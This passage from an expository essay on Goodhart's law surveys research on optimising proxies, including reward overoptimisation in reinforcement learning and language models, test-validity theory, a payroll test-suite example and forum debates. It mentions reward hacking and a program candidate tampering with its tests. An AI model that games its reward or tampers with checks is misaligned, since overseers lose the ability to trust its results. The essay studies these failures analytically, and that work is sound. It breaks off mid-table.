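As the passing score rises further, the average approaches 0.5, the same as choosing at random. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this a *strong* Goodhart's law, because among the candidates that pass, higher scores go with lower true values. Maxwell's advice therefore fails for this kind of noise. Moderate selection does much better than extreme selection, although extreme selection does no worse than chance in this example.

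When the goal and the error both follow normal distributions, the error has a thin tail. If the errors vary a tenth as much as the goal, scores remain informative until someone keeps only about one candidate in 5,000 billion billion. When both follow power laws, a very high score most likely comes from whichever has the longer tail, because it takes extreme values more often. If the goal has the longer tail, the proxy remains excellent under optimisation pressure.

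Choosing candidates by a proxy can harm the goal even when the two are highly correlated. For power-law errors and a goal with a fixed range, El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that a correlation of 0.9 justifies choosing roughly the top half of candidates and no fewer. A correlation of 0.99 justifies choosing the top 14 per cent, and choosing the top 1 per cent requires a correlation of 0.99995. These figures do not apply to every heavy-tailed error. In one case where the goal also followed a power law, the harm appeared only at about the top one in four million.

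Results can be much worse if the error depends on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every true value, but has a longer tail for worse candidates. As the passing score rises, terrible candidates make up a growing share of those that pass, and the average true value of the passing candidates falls without limit.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study two cases of dependence in detail. In one, the goal and the error are jointly normal. Let *a* be the variance of the goal, *b* the variance of the error and *c* their covariance. For a high passing score *m*, the average true value of the candidates that pass is close to

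*m* × (*a* + *c*) / (*a* + *b* + 2*c*).

They assume that the goal varies more than the error, which makes this fraction positive, so the average true value keeps rising with the passing score. The correlation between proxy and goal among the candidates that pass still shrinks to zero. They call this outcome *benign* because harder selection still improves the result, even though the score no longer separates the best candidates from one another.

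In their other case, the goal follows an exponential distribution, the error follows a power law, and large errors tend to occur with low true values. As the passing score rises, the average true value of the selected candidates falls towards zero, its minimum. It falls faster when the error has a shorter tail. A tenfold rise in the passing score divides the average by about 100 for one error distribution and by about 1,000 for another with a shorter tail. When the error is independent of the goal, by contrast, a longer tail does more damage. The tail alone therefore does not determine the harm, and two worked cases are not enough to establish a general rule for dependent errors.

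The two papers define "strong" and "weak" differently. Majka and El-Mhamdi use "strong" only when the goal falls to its minimum, so they would class the decline to 0.5 in the table as weak.

In practice, observing the tail directly requires many extreme candidates whose true value is known. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suspect that long tails are common where an algorithm changes its own environment. They simulated a recommendation algorithm whose user gradually comes to prefer what it has already shown. The proxy gave the user's original taste ten times too much weight. Across 100,000 settings of the algorithm, proxy and goal had a correlation of 0.8. The setting with the best proxy score, 61,099, scored only 986 on the goal, while another setting scored 56,539 on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not consider such a simple simulation compelling evidence about real systems.

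### Guarantees for every route

Neth's conditions are about the final state, and the tail results are about averages. A user who may stop a search at any point might want a stronger guarantee, that raising the proxy never lowers true value. Skalse and colleagues call this unhackability.

Their cleaning robot example shows that changing the value of one room can make a proxy hackable, even when the proxy counts every room. Suppose the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 to the owner, while the proxy counts each as 1. If the robot simply chooses which rooms to clean, this proxy is unhackable, because any two rooms are worth more than any one. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the proxy becomes hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning the kitchen alone, although those two rooms are worth only 2.5.

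If the agent may also choose at random, as with the coin toss, only a proxy that ranks all behaviours equally or exactly as the true reward does is unhackable. This theorem also assumes at least two actions and no situation that the agent cannot reach. Its proof is simplest if the agent may choose one complete plan at random at the start and then follow it:

1. Suppose that proxy and true reward never disagree, and that neither ranks everything equally. Then some plan is best by both, and some plan is worst by both.
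2. Mixing these two plans with different probabilities gives every level of reward between the worst and the best.
3. Take any other plan. One mixture matches its proxy reward, and one matches its true reward.
4. If these are different mixtures, a mixture halfway between them is better than the plan by one reward and worse by the other, which contradicts the assumption.
5. They must therefore be the same mixture for every plan, so both rewards rank all plans in the same order.

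For instance, suppose a house has three rooms, each worth 1 point when cleaned, and the proxy omits the kitchen. Cleaning only the kitchen earns 1 point of true reward, a third of the possible total, and no proxy reward. The halfway mixture, which cleans the whole house with probability one sixth and otherwise does nothing, earns more proxy reward on average (a third of a point) but less true reward (half a point).

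The theorem shows that a harmful step nearly always exists, but it doesn't show that training will take it. Skalse and colleagues leave open how safe a hackable proxy is when optimisation is limited or when the user can tolerate a small chance of harm.

### How often training goes wrong

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai and colleagues measured how often this happens in small simulated worlds, including grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, branching trees, and random networks of up to 512 situations. For each world, they drew two reward functions at random. One served as the true reward, and blends of the two served as proxies at varying distances from it. They optimised each proxy under increasing pressure and recorded the true reward.

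The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of the experiments, which produced 30,400 data points. This figure includes drops of any size. The experiments used randomly generated rewards, so the figure is not an estimate of how often a carefully designed proxy will fail.

Karwowski and colleagues explain the pattern geometrically. They describe each way of behaving by how often the agent takes each action in each situation. All the possible behaviours then form a solid with flat faces, and each reward function corresponds to the direction in which that reward increases fastest. Training moves the agent roughly in the proxy's direction. If the proxy's and the true reward's directions are less than 90 degrees apart, the true reward rises at first. When the agent reaches a face of the solid, it has to change direction and move along that face, which may lower the true reward. The same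 can happen at each further face. In Neth's example the cost limit has the same effect as a face, because true value starts to fall once *x* can rise only if *y* falls.

This picture also gives a rule for when to stop training. Suppose the proxy's direction is at most 20 degrees from the true reward's. An agent moving at 70 degrees to the proxy's direction could then be moving at 90 degrees to the true reward's, where the true reward stops rising. Training should therefore stop once the agent turns more than 70 degrees from the proxy's direction, even though the proxy is still rising at about a third of its fastest possible rate.

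The rule prevented every decline in the experiments, but it often stops optimisation while the true reward is still rising, because it allows for the worst possible true reward within the assumed angle. The average loss was between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward, depending on the size and type of world. The rule also requires someone to know how far the proxy might be from the true reward, and if they underestimate this, the guarantee no longer holds.

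Gao, Schulman and Hilton found a similar curve for language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). As Karwowski and colleagues describe the study, Gao and colleagues treated a "gold standard" reward function as the true objective and trained a reward model to imitate it. They then optimised a language model against the reward model. The language model's score on the gold standard rose and then fell, less steeply when the reward model was larger or had more training data. This design made the true score easy to measure, but it tested only how well one reward function stands in for another. The gold standard may itself differ from what people want.

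### How much pressure is safe

A fall in true reward is not always disastrous. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, observe that most examples of reward hacking in the earlier literature were benign, and that designers could typically fix them by changing the objective. Their theory concerns much more capable agents that pursue a fixed objective that depends only on outcomes.

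They compare two ways of acting without any information about what people want. An agent that acts at random does little damage, because it lacks the skill to do more. A highly capable agent that maximises an unrelated objective could rearrange the world to suit that objective, with terrible results. The theory assumes that such results are far worse than the present state. Like Neth's Actual Balance, this assumption means there is a lot to lose.

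Under these conditions, Marklund and colleagues prove that a proxy must contain a minimum amount of information about the true objective if maximising it is to keep expected value above a chosen safety threshold:

information ≥ *D* / *p*.

Here *p* is the average chance that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable outcome. *D* is a Kullback–Leibler divergence that grows as the value of maximising an unrelated objective approaches zero. *D* is divided by *p* because any particular good outcome is probably out of reach, so the proxy must also identify others.

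With a safety threshold of 0.5 and a value of 0.01 for the unrelated objective (counting half a standard deviation as a margin), *D* is about 2.3 bits. If *p* is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits, or only about 0.3 megabytes. By contrast, for an agent that maintains a company's software, Marklund and colleagues suggest terabytes to specify a single outcome, and millions or billions of such outcomes. But *D* grows slowly as the unrelated objective's value shrinks, reaching only about 14 bits at a value of one in a billion, so their conclusion requires acceptable outcomes to be extremely rare.

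The main theorem also assumes that an agent can learn nothing about one outcome from another. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to outcomes that fall into known groups of equal value, and argue that this grouping would not make the task manageable, but they leave other forms of generalisation to future work. The theorem therefore shows how a catastrophe could happen, but does not establish that real objectives meet its assumptions.

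The same paper proves a more hopeful result, Goldilocks' law. For any limit above zero on how much information a proxy may contain about the true objective, some proxy within that limit, optimised at some level of pressure, does better than acting without information. This holds for finite sets of outcomes and behaviours, provided that some of the best uninformed behaviours are in fact better than others. The theorem does not guarantee that anyone can find the right level of pressure.

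Neth suggests watching the true value and stopping as soon as it starts to fall. A government might do this with a policy if it can tell whether things are getting better or worse, even without measuring exactly how good they are. He points out that this can be hard to judge, since the damage may appear late or have some other cause. On the route from (3, 3), the total starts to fall when *x* passes 3.58, but someone who measures only *x* will see steady improvement up to 4.25.

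## How an artifact is linked to the purpose it serves

In Neth's example, *x* is a proxy only because the person also cares about *y*. Someone who wanted only happiness could maximise *x* without harm, since *x* would be their whole goal, even though the measure, the resource limit and the search would be the same. "Proxy" therefore describes a relation between an artifact, a purpose and the claims that link them, so nobody can tell whether an artifact is a proxy by examining the artifact alone.

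### One test suite and four statements

Suppose a firm pays its staff with a payroll program, and its programmers have written 200 tests. Each test gives the program an employee's hourly rate and hours for one week, then compares the program's answer with an amount that a programmer worked out from the written requirements. If every test passes, someone might conclude any of four things:

1. The program gives the expected amounts for the 200 weeks in the tests.
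2. It meets its written requirements for every week that anyone might work.
3. It calculates pay according to the pay rules, meaning the law and the staff's contracts.
4. It pays people what the firm owes them.

The staff care about the fourth statement, but the tests directly establish only the first. Each step from one statement to the next needs a further claim, called a *link*. The first link is that a program that correctly handles these 200 weeks also correctly handles the rest. The second is that the requirements state the pay rules correctly, and the third is that following the rules gives people the money the firm owes them. These links form the *chain of justification* for relying on the tests to protect people's pay.

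Any of these links can fail while the others hold. Suppose overtime, paid at one and a half times the normal rate, starts after 40 hours in a week under the requirements but after 8 hours in a day under the contracts. An employee on £20 an hour works four ten-hour days. The program pays 40 × £20 = £800, but under the contract the firm owes £880, made up of 32 × £20 for the ordinary hours and 8 × £30 for the overtime. All 200 tests still pass, because the programmers worked out the expected amounts from the same mistaken requirements. More tests based on these requirements would strengthen the first link but would not reveal the £80 underpayment.

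The first link fails if, say, the program crashes on a week with no hours and no test includes such a week. The last link fails if a manager tells staff to clock out before they clean up, because the program then applies the right rules to hours that leave out the cleaning time.

The set *A* of programs that pass the tests stays the same from one statement to the next, but the set *G* of programs that meet the goal changes. For the first statement, *G* consists of the programs that give the 200 expected amounts. This is the same set as *A*, so the suite is exact, provided that no program can tamper with the tests as one of GenProg's candidates did. For each later statement, *A* contains programs outside *G*, so the suite is a proxy.

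### Validating a use of a test

Psychologists have argued along these lines for decades, because they often want to measure things nobody can observe directly. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, imagine a test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. If the purpose is to predict sweating, that correlation and the conditions of the study are all the evidence anyone needs. The claim that the test measures anxiety needs more evidence, since the test might measure academic ambition instead. To find out which it measures, a researcher could threaten students with a loss of money and see whether the scores still predict sweating, or check whether the scores correlate with social class and career plans, as ambition probably would.

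The same test therefore needs different evidence for different purposes. Cronbach and Meehl conclude: "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." This is now the official view in educational testing. Shepard (2016) notes in *Evaluating test validity* that the profession's *Standards* define validity by how well evidence and theory support an interpretation of the scores for a proposed use.

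Kane (1990) turned this idea into a procedure in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*. An evaluator writes out the argument from a test score to a decision, including its assumptions, then looks for evidence on the most doubtful assumptions. In his example, a college uses an algebra test to decide which new students can start calculus and which must first take a remedial course. The argument has three obvious assumptions: students need algebra to succeed in calculus, the test measures the algebra they need, and the pass mark is in the right place.

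Kane then adds several assumptions that are easy to miss. The remedial course must teach the missing algebra, and students who pass the test must have little to gain from taking the course. The college must also be right to prefer two courses to a single, more flexible one. If the remedial course is useless, the test won't help the students who fail it, even if it measures algebra perfectly. Kane thinks faults in such arguments usually lie in the assumptions, especially the hidden ones, because errors of logic are easier to spot and fix.

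Later accounts of Kane's method, such as *A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, divide the argument into four steps. *Scoring* turns an observation into a score, *generalisation* extends the score to performance in the test setting as a whole, *extrapolation* extends that to the real world, and *implications* lead to a decision. The first payroll link is a generalisation from 200 weeks to all weeks. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) adapts the method to machine learning in five steps, the last of which goes from a model's performance on a task to a rule for making decisions for a particular purpose.

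Some researchers think that this approach makes the word "validity" cover too much. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) argues that it includes so many considerations in validity that it is hard to say where validity has been established. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, argues that what a score means and whether people should use it are incompatible concerns that need separate treatment. But a chain of justification already has separate links for the claim that the algebra test measures algebra and the claim that the college should act on the scores. An evaluator can report that the first claim is sound and the second is not, without deciding which one to call "validity".

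### Four kinds of link

Links differ in what supports them, and therefore in what can break them.

| Support for the link | Payroll example | What can break it |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | A program that passes all 200 tests gives the 200 expected amounts | Nothing, if the tests ran properly |
| Proof | The program meets its requirements for every possible week | One week in which it does not, or a false assumption in the proof |
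| Measurement | Pay matched the contracts in 990 of 1,000 ordinary weeks | A larger error rate in a later audit, or a change in the kind of weeks people work |
| Conjecture | The time sheets show the hours people worked, though nobody has checked | The first careful check |

A link that is true by definition is safe, but only because someone has chosen what a word means. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, an experimenter defines an animal's hunger as the time since it last ate, so a clock measures hunger perfectly. A scientist who thinks of hunger as the body's need for food will reject this definition because it ignores how much energy the animal has used. The doubt is now about the next link, from "hours since feeding" to "need for food". Similarly, the firm could define correct pay as whatever the requirements specify. Its error reports would then no longer include the £80, but the employee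 would still be underpaid by that amount.

A proof covers every case that satisfies its assumptions, so a single counterexample shows that something in it is wrong. In the payroll chain, only the link between the program and its requirements could be proved, and mistakes elsewhere could still leave people with the wrong pay. The contracts are in ordinary language, so a person has to read them and decide what they mean before anyone can prove anything about them.

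A measured link has an error rate, such as one error in a hundred weeks, which applies only to the weeks somebody measured. A conjectured link has no measured error rate. According to Schimmack's *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, conjectured links are common in psychology because few researchers carry out the tests Cronbach and Meehl called for, so the construct validity of many popular measures is unknown.

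Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, describes a conjectured link that failed when researchers measured it. Companies that sell legal research software advertised AI tools as free of hallucinations (invented or false statements) because the tools drew on trusted legal databases. Magesh and colleagues found that the companies had published no evidence for this claim. In their tests, products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters each hallucinated on more than 17 per cent of queries.

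### Sound studies that do not add up to a chain

Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, repeats the saying that a chain of reasoning is only as strong as its weakest link. Reynolds replies that this assumes the links form a chain. Different people often produce the evidence for different links, and two good studies may be unrelated.

He imagines a law firm that wants an AI tool to draft research memos. One study finds that a model answers 90 per cent of legal questions correctly when the question comes with all the necessary material. Another finds that lawyers catch 99 per cent of the invented citations in the tool's drafts. Both results could be right even if a fifth of the finished memos leave out a court decision that settles the matter. The first study didn't test whether the tool can find the relevant decisions, and the lawyers in the second checked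 only for invented citations.

Reynolds suggests catching such gaps by describing both ends of every link in five respects: what people evaluated, on which cases, under what conditions, with what outcome and over what period. The description at the end of one link should match the description at the start of the next, or somebody should supply evidence that the difference is harmless. An audit of last year's payroll, for example, doesn't support a claim about this year's if the contracts changed in January.

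Even when the descriptions match, the conclusion may not follow. This version of Reynolds's second example uses invented numbers and makes the contrast as sharp as possible. Two AI systems each draft 1,000 memos on the same requests. The system with the higher benchmark score produces 50 defective drafts, and the other produces 450. Reviewers catch 450 of the 500 defects, or 90 per cent. It is tempting to multiply:

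| System | Defective drafts | Predicted defects after review | Actual defects after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher score | 50 | 5 | 50 |
| Lower score | 450 | 45 | 0 |

The prediction goes wrong because the stronger system's defects are all missing court decisions, which the reviewers never notice, while the weaker system's are all invented citations, which they always catch. Both studies are accurate, and they concern the same systems, requests and defects. But the chance that reviewers miss a defect depends on which system made it, so the correct calculation for each system is

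P(defective memo) = P(defective draft) × P(reviewers miss it, *given this system*).

We can replace the second factor with an average over both systems only if reviewers are equally likely to catch the defect in a defective draft whatever the system's score. A firm that chose the system with the better benchmark score would get ten times as many defective memos as it expected.

### Links under selection

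The law firm mistakenly applied an average to a case it had chosen because of that case's score. People can make the same mistake with a single link, even a carefully measured one.

Suppose the payroll firm counts the steps from time sheets to bank accounts separately, which gives its chain five links:

- A program that passes the tests meets its requirements.
- The requirements state the pay rules.
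- The time sheets show the hours people worked.
- The rules, applied to those hours, give the amount the firm owes.
- The bank pays that amount.

Suppose also that each of the five links fails in 1 per cent of ordinary weeks, counting each employee's week separately. If pay is wrong only when at least one link fails, it is wrong in at most 5 per cent of ordinary weeks, so pay can be wrong up to five times as often as any one link fails. This limit holds whether or not the failures are independent, but it assumes that all five rates describe the same population of weeks. If the failures are independent, the limit falls to 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9 per cent, and if all five links fail in the same weeks, it falls to 1 per cent.

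The firm now buys scheduling software. For each employee, the software draws 1,000 possible 40-hour weeks at random, uses the payroll program to work out what each would cost, and picks the cheapest. The firm also pays a travel allowance of £5 for every day worked:

| Week | Cost according to the program | Amount the firm owes |
|---|---|---|
| Five eight-hour days | £825 | £825 |
| Four ten-hour days | £820 | £900 |

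The software therefore picks a week of four ten-hour days whenever it draws one. If such weeks make up 1 per cent of ordinary weeks and the rest have five eight-hour days, the chance that 1,000 draws include at least one is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99996.

The link between the requirements and the pay rules holds in 99 per cent of ordinary weeks, but it fails in nearly every week the software chooses. Even if the software chose from only 100 draws, the link would fail about 63 per cent of the time. This happens without anyone trying to cheat the staff, because the software selects the lowest cost and the program's mistake makes the weeks it gets wrong look cheap.

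This result assumes that each draw has the same 1 per cent chance of breaking the link, independently of the others. A thousand slight variations on one week would give the software far fewer chances to break it. Software that learned from earlier results might find a ten-hour day after a few attempts.

The weeks that break the link must also score better than the others. Without the travel allowance, the program would calculate a cost of £800 for both kinds of week, and software that broke ties at random would choose ten-hour days only 1 per cent of the time, however many weeks it considered. If the program had overpaid for ten-hour days instead, the software would have avoided them, and the link would have become more reliable under selection.

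Finally, the 1 per cent has to be a share of weeks. It could instead be a lawyer's doubt about a single fact, such as whether she has read the overtime clause correctly. All 1,000 weeks share that fact, so examining more of them leaves the chance of a misreading at 1 per cent. But if she has misread the clause, the software will probably find the weeks where the misreading matters.

The kind of support a link has therefore matters much more under selection than in ordinary use. A measurement gives a failure rate for one population of cases, and selection changes that population. Lowering the rate postpones the problem. If a link fails in one ordinary week in 100,000, a search of 1,000 weeks will probably find no failure, but a search of 100,000 weeks has a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one. A definition or a correct proof rules out failures within its assumptions, however long the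 search.

Cronbach and Meehl mention a way to test a measured link under pressure, crediting the psychologist Harold Gulliksen. If coaching raises pupils' test scores, the test remains a valid measure of intellectual ability if their schoolwork also improves, and is a poor one if it doesn't. The payroll firm could run a similar check by using the scheduling software for a trial month and asking a lawyer to work out what it owes for the weeks the software picked. Reynolds calls this kind of evidence *replacement*, because it comes directly from the setting where people will use the result and bypasses the earlier links. It can support a decision about this software with these contracts, but it does not fix the payroll tests.

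### Finding the link that failed

An employee who worked four ten-hour days and received £820 instead of £900 knows that something is wrong, but not what. In the early twentieth century, the French physicist Pierre Duhem similarly argued that a physicist can never test one hypothesis alone, because every prediction also relies on other theories and on assumptions about the instruments. A failed prediction shows only that there is at least one error somewhere in the hypothesis, the other theories or the assumptions.

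Cronbach and Meehl apply this reasoning to psychological tests: "If the prediction is not confirmed, any link in the chain may be wrong." The test may not measure what its designer intended, the theory behind the prediction may be false, or the experiment may have been a bad one. A researcher should blame the test if the theory already has strong and varied support, and the theory if the test has the better record. Most cases in psychology fell between these extremes, and Cronbach and Meehl describe the researcher's choice as a gamble about where to invest effort. But they say that people who use a test to make decisions about others should stop using it after a failed prediction until somebody has resolved the conflict.

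The payroll firm has an easier task because it can check each statement in the chain separately. It can rerun the program on the employee's hours and confirm that £820 is what the requirements specify. The time sheet and the bank statement are also correct. The remaining check is to compare the requirements with the contract, which reveals the mistake about overtime.

Knowing which link failed does not yet explain why. Mateusz, in *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, a forum post that credits its ideas to his colleague Justin, offers a way to classify the mistake. The post represents a situation as a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. Someone changes one variable in the hope of improving a second, and usually sees the result only through a third, which is the measurement. Their beliefs about the diagram can be wrong in three respects:

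- *Structure*: they have the wrong variables or arrows. The payroll requirements make this mistake, since overtime pay depends on the length of each day and they mention only the week.
- *Function*: the variables and arrows are right but the formula is wrong, for example if the requirements set overtime at one and a quarter times the normal rate.
- *Randomness*: the formula is right, but they misjudge how chance factors vary. The firm might expect errors in its time sheets to be small, when a few of them are enormous.

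The typology also sorts cases by when the belief went wrong. It may have been false from the start, or true until circumstances changed, as when a firm signs new contracts but keeps the old requirements. Or it may seem to have been true until somebody acted on it. The scheduling software looks like the last kind, because the payroll program was nearly always right before the firm used it to choose people's hours.

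Mateusz concedes, however, that an action cannot strictly break a correct diagram. If it appears to, the diagram must have left something out. Here the diagram had always lacked an arrow from daily hours to overtime pay, which did no harm while almost everybody worked eight-hour days. A link that has worked well for years may therefore contain a structural mistake that only selection will reveal. The classification also helps with repairs. Adding daily hours to the payroll program's requirements would have fixed the program, whereas a better estimate of how often ten-hour days occur would not.

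The typology fits the link between time sheets and the hours people worked, because whether they match depends on causes. It is less useful for checking whether the requirements state the pay rules, which mainly involves interpreting two documents, and a causal diagram adds little to that.

### The first thermometers

The payroll firm could check each link against something independent, such as a contract or a bank statement. People who invent a new kind of measurement may have nothing independent to check it against. Suppose someone proposes to measure temperature by the height of a column of mercury. To confirm that the height rises and falls with the temperature, they would already need a thermometer.

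Cronbach and Meehl describe how scientists escaped this circularity. The scientists began with the sense of touch, which is unreliable but not useless, and found that the mercury usually stood higher when things felt hotter. Observers agreed more closely on the height of the column than on how hot something felt. With the thermometer, they also found regularities that they could not find by touch. Samples of the same substance melted at almost the same reading, and the pressure of a gas rose almost linearly with the height of the mercury. Eventually the kinetic theory, which explains heat by the motion of tiny particles, also explained why the mercury expanded.

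By then the thermometer was more trustworthy than touch, the original standard, and nobody would have corrected a thermometer by touching the water. Cronbach and Meehl say that science had lifted itself by its bootstraps, "but in a legitimate and fruitful way". The link between mercury and temperature rested on many results, since no single comparison could have justified it. Those results would have been a strange coincidence if the column had been responding to something else.

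Cronbach and Meehl see the same pattern in the Binet intelligence test. Psychologists first valued it because its scores tended to agree with teachers' opinions of their pupils. By 1955, if a child had an IQ of 135 and three teachers complained that he was stupid, psychologists would trust the score and look for another explanation for the complaints. This parallel is less convincing, because Cronbach and Meehl mention nothing comparable to the kinetic theory for the Binet test. Without such support, a test can replace the standard it was first checked against simply because people have grown used to the test.

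Even a thermometer whose readings we have good reason to trust serves some purposes better than others. Its reading is excellent evidence of the air temperature, but only a proxy, and sometimes a poor one, for how cold someone will feel outside, which also depends on the wind.

### If everything is a proxy for something

The relational account seems to make every artifact a proxy, since people can always name some purpose that it serves imperfectly. Some writers accept this. *Optimizing things* (2014), a blog post about choosing what to optimise, describes a statistical model that makes smaller errors than the old one but lowers the product's usage figures. Those figures are not the real aim either, and the post concludes that "everything is a proxy metric" for something like shareholder value.

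In a Hacker News thread under a comment by AnthonyMouse, godelski defends a narrower claim, that every *measurement* is a proxy. Even a laser rangefinder, godelski says, measures distance indirectly, by timing a pulse of light to an object and back and converting the time into a length. The Substack essay *trying to do something you probably shouldn't* argues instead that direct measurements of what goes into a process and what comes out are "not proxies for anything" and that nobody can game them.

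These writers disagree less than they appear to, because they have different purposes in mind. "Proxy" is a relative term, like "north of". Every town is north of somewhere, but the phrase is still useful because the answer is definite once somebody names the second place. Likewise, someone who calls the payroll suite a proxy also needs to say which purpose it is a proxy for.

The essay's view is right for anyone who wants the measured output itself. If a factory only needs to make a certain number of nails, the number is not a proxy, but it becomes one once somebody wants to build with the nails. Even when the number is the goal, the claim that nobody can game such a measurement is too strong, because a person or program may be able to interfere with the counting.

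An estimate can support a sound check, even though Godelski is right that an estimate is all a ruler gives. Suppose a shelf fits an alcove if it is between 995 and 1,000 millimetres long, and the ruler is never wrong by more than 1 millimetre. A carpenter who accepts only shelves that measure between 996 and 999 millimetres will never accept one that doesn't fit, however many are measured. The check will reject a few good shelves, so it is sound but not complete. It would stop being sound if someone found a way to make shelves whose measurements were wrong by more than a millimetre.

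People can still disagree about which purpose to treat as fixed, and about whether paying wages correctly is only a means to a further purpose. In practice, different people are often responsible for different parts of the chain. A contractor who promised a program that meets the requirements has kept that promise, and for the contractor's purpose the requirements are exact. The employee who is £80 short has a complaint against whoever wrote the requirements. Reynolds similarly argues that AI developers and the organisations that use their systems must each supply part of the evidence, because neither can observe the whole chain.

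## Is every specification a proxy?

Whether an artifact is a proxy depends on the purpose someone states for it, but people may be unable to state their purposes accurately. If every description of a goal only approximates what the person wants, no specification is exact, and people can only replace a poor proxy with a better one.

### The recursive argument

The blogger nostalgebraist argues along these lines in a post that Kaj_Sotala (2020) quotes in *nostalgebraist: Recursive Goodhart's Law*, on the forum LessWrong. The argument begins with the difficulty of explaining to a sceptic why it is bad to be affected by Goodhart's law:

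1. To show that optimising a metric is bad, someone has to show that the results are worse, which requires a standard for judging results.
2. Any such standard, on close enough examination, has Goodhart problems of its own.
3. Whatever the explanation treats as the true goal is therefore only a better proxy.

The commenter abramdemski says that someone who writes down a "true goal" next to a proxy has probably written down two proxies, one better than the other.

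In one example, Alice, who follows a cautious rule of thumb, wins more money than Bob, who calculates the best plan from his model of the world. This can persuade the sceptic only if the sceptic agrees that more money is better, so the example has a target of its own. Neth's example works the same way, with *x* + *y* as the target.

The premise that criticism requires a standard is true only in a weak sense, because a person who can compare two outcomes can say that a proxy has failed, even without a formula to maximise. An employee who receives £820 instead of £900 can tell that this is worse without a theory of fair pay. Neth doesn't assume that anyone can write down the true value function, and his two Balance conditions only compare states as better or worse. The conditions hold for *x* + *y* exactly when they hold for any other function that ranks the states in the same order. A person's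 judgement becomes a target only when somebody starts optimising for a favourable judgement.

Another commenter, Dagon, reports never meeting serious objections when explaining how Goodhart's law might affect a particular metric. Dagon finds it harder to choose other metrics as a cross-check, or to decide what should prompt people to reconsider the original metric. Dagon writes that working out the conditions in which a metric is good enough takes effort but is generally achievable.

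### Infections and reported infections

Brendan Long replies to nostalgebraist with the example of someone who donates to a COVID-19 charity and judges it by official case numbers. The charity could lower these numbers by bribing people not to report cases, or by making tests harder to get. But the donor wants fewer actual cases, achieved by methods they would accept. Long considers this goal well defined, although nobody can measure it. The number of people infected today is a fact, whether or not anyone has counted them.

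The Substack writer Dan Davies makes a similar point about management in *goodhart as epistemologist*. A thermostat both measures and targets the temperature of a room, yet temperature remains a good measure of what the thermostat is there to control. The number of smallpox infections is also a very good measure of progress towards eliminating the disease. Davies concludes that Goodhart's law is about intermediate quantities, such as the money supply, and that people should target what they care about even when something related is easier to measure. He adds that this doesn't guarantee success, because gaming is a more general problem. A thermostat next to a radiator will leave the rest of the room cold, and if a health service punishes districts for smallpox, they will probably report fewer of their cases.

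Kaj_Sotala replies to Long that fewer COVID-19 cases are probably not the donor's ultimate goal. The donor may want to prevent deaths or help society, and following such a chain of goals far enough is likely to lead to one that is no longer well defined.

Long's own example shows some of this difficulty. He notes that an AI could bring official case numbers down perfectly by killing everyone, but this would bring actual cases down too. To exclude it, he adds that the method must pass "a filter defined by my brain". This moves most of the difficulty into the filter, which is definite only if he would give the same verdict on a method whenever and however he was asked, and people's verdicts often vary with the timing and wording of the question.

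But Kaj_Sotala's reply changes the goal. Reducing infections may be a proxy for improving society, but it can also be the goal itself, and then it is not a proxy. Likewise, the usual specification for sorting whole numbers is exact for that task, whatever the user wants the sorted list for. The claim that every standard has Goodhart problems is therefore false for some goals, though it may still be true of everything people want for its own sake.

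Another comment suggests that a standard can be good enough without being the goal itself. A student, betulaster, confessed to a professor that he had been passing exams by looking for patterns in old papers and learning only the topics that tended to come up. The professor replied that students can cheat on a good exam, but only in ways so intelligent that they could have passed honestly. Such an exam would be a sound check, because everyone who passed would have the ability it was meant to test. The student's exams may not have been that good, since he felt he was passing without learning the subject.

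### When there is no definite goal

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) defend a version of the recursive argument for general-purpose AI systems, which developers train to satisfy human preferences. They hold that the true goal is "inexpressible in mathematical terms". A learning algorithm needs an explicit function to maximise, but human preferences are vague, depend on context and leave many unusual cases undecided. Any explicit function will therefore differ from what the developers want. El-Mhamdi and Hoang showed that the harm from optimising a proxy can depend on the tail of its error. Maier and colleagues argue that developers cannot know this tail if nobody can write down the goal, so they cannot tell in advance when further optimisation will start to do harm. They conclude that developers need to limit optimisation.

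Their evidence is too weak to justify the word "inexpressible". They say that translating preferences into a function has historically been difficult and that nobody has solved the problem, which does not prove that nobody can. People can also learn something about an error without a formula for the goal. For example, the payroll firm's lawyer can work out what the firm owes for any particular week, and a few hundred such answers would show how often the program is wrong. But they would reveal little about very rare errors, which may matter most under strong optimisation.

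Maier and colleagues also point out that even one person rarely has a coherent set of preferences. In experiments, people systematically break the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, a set of conditions under which someone's choices amount to maximising the average of some utility function. But this causes trouble for the paper's argument about the tails of the error, which is the difference between the proxy and the true goal. If no function represents the true goal, that difference doesn't exist and can't have a tail. The theorems on Goodhart's law apply to people who have a definite goal that they can't write down, which is a different problem from having no consistent goal.

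David Manheim, who co-wrote the four-mechanism taxonomy, describes that problem in the thread on nostalgebraist's post. A child in a sweet shop has one dollar and wants everything. No metric for choosing what to buy will make the child happy, and any choice will lead to a tantrum later. Manheim says this isn't really Goodhart's law, because the problem is the child's incompatible desires rather than the choice of metric.

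He is certain that groups have this problem too, and cites Arrow's theorem, a result on the impossibility of combining individual rankings in a way that meets several reasonable conditions. A small example shows the difficulty. Three neighbours rank three uses for a piece of land:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | park | library | pool |
| Ben | library | pool | park |
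| Cal | pool | park | library |

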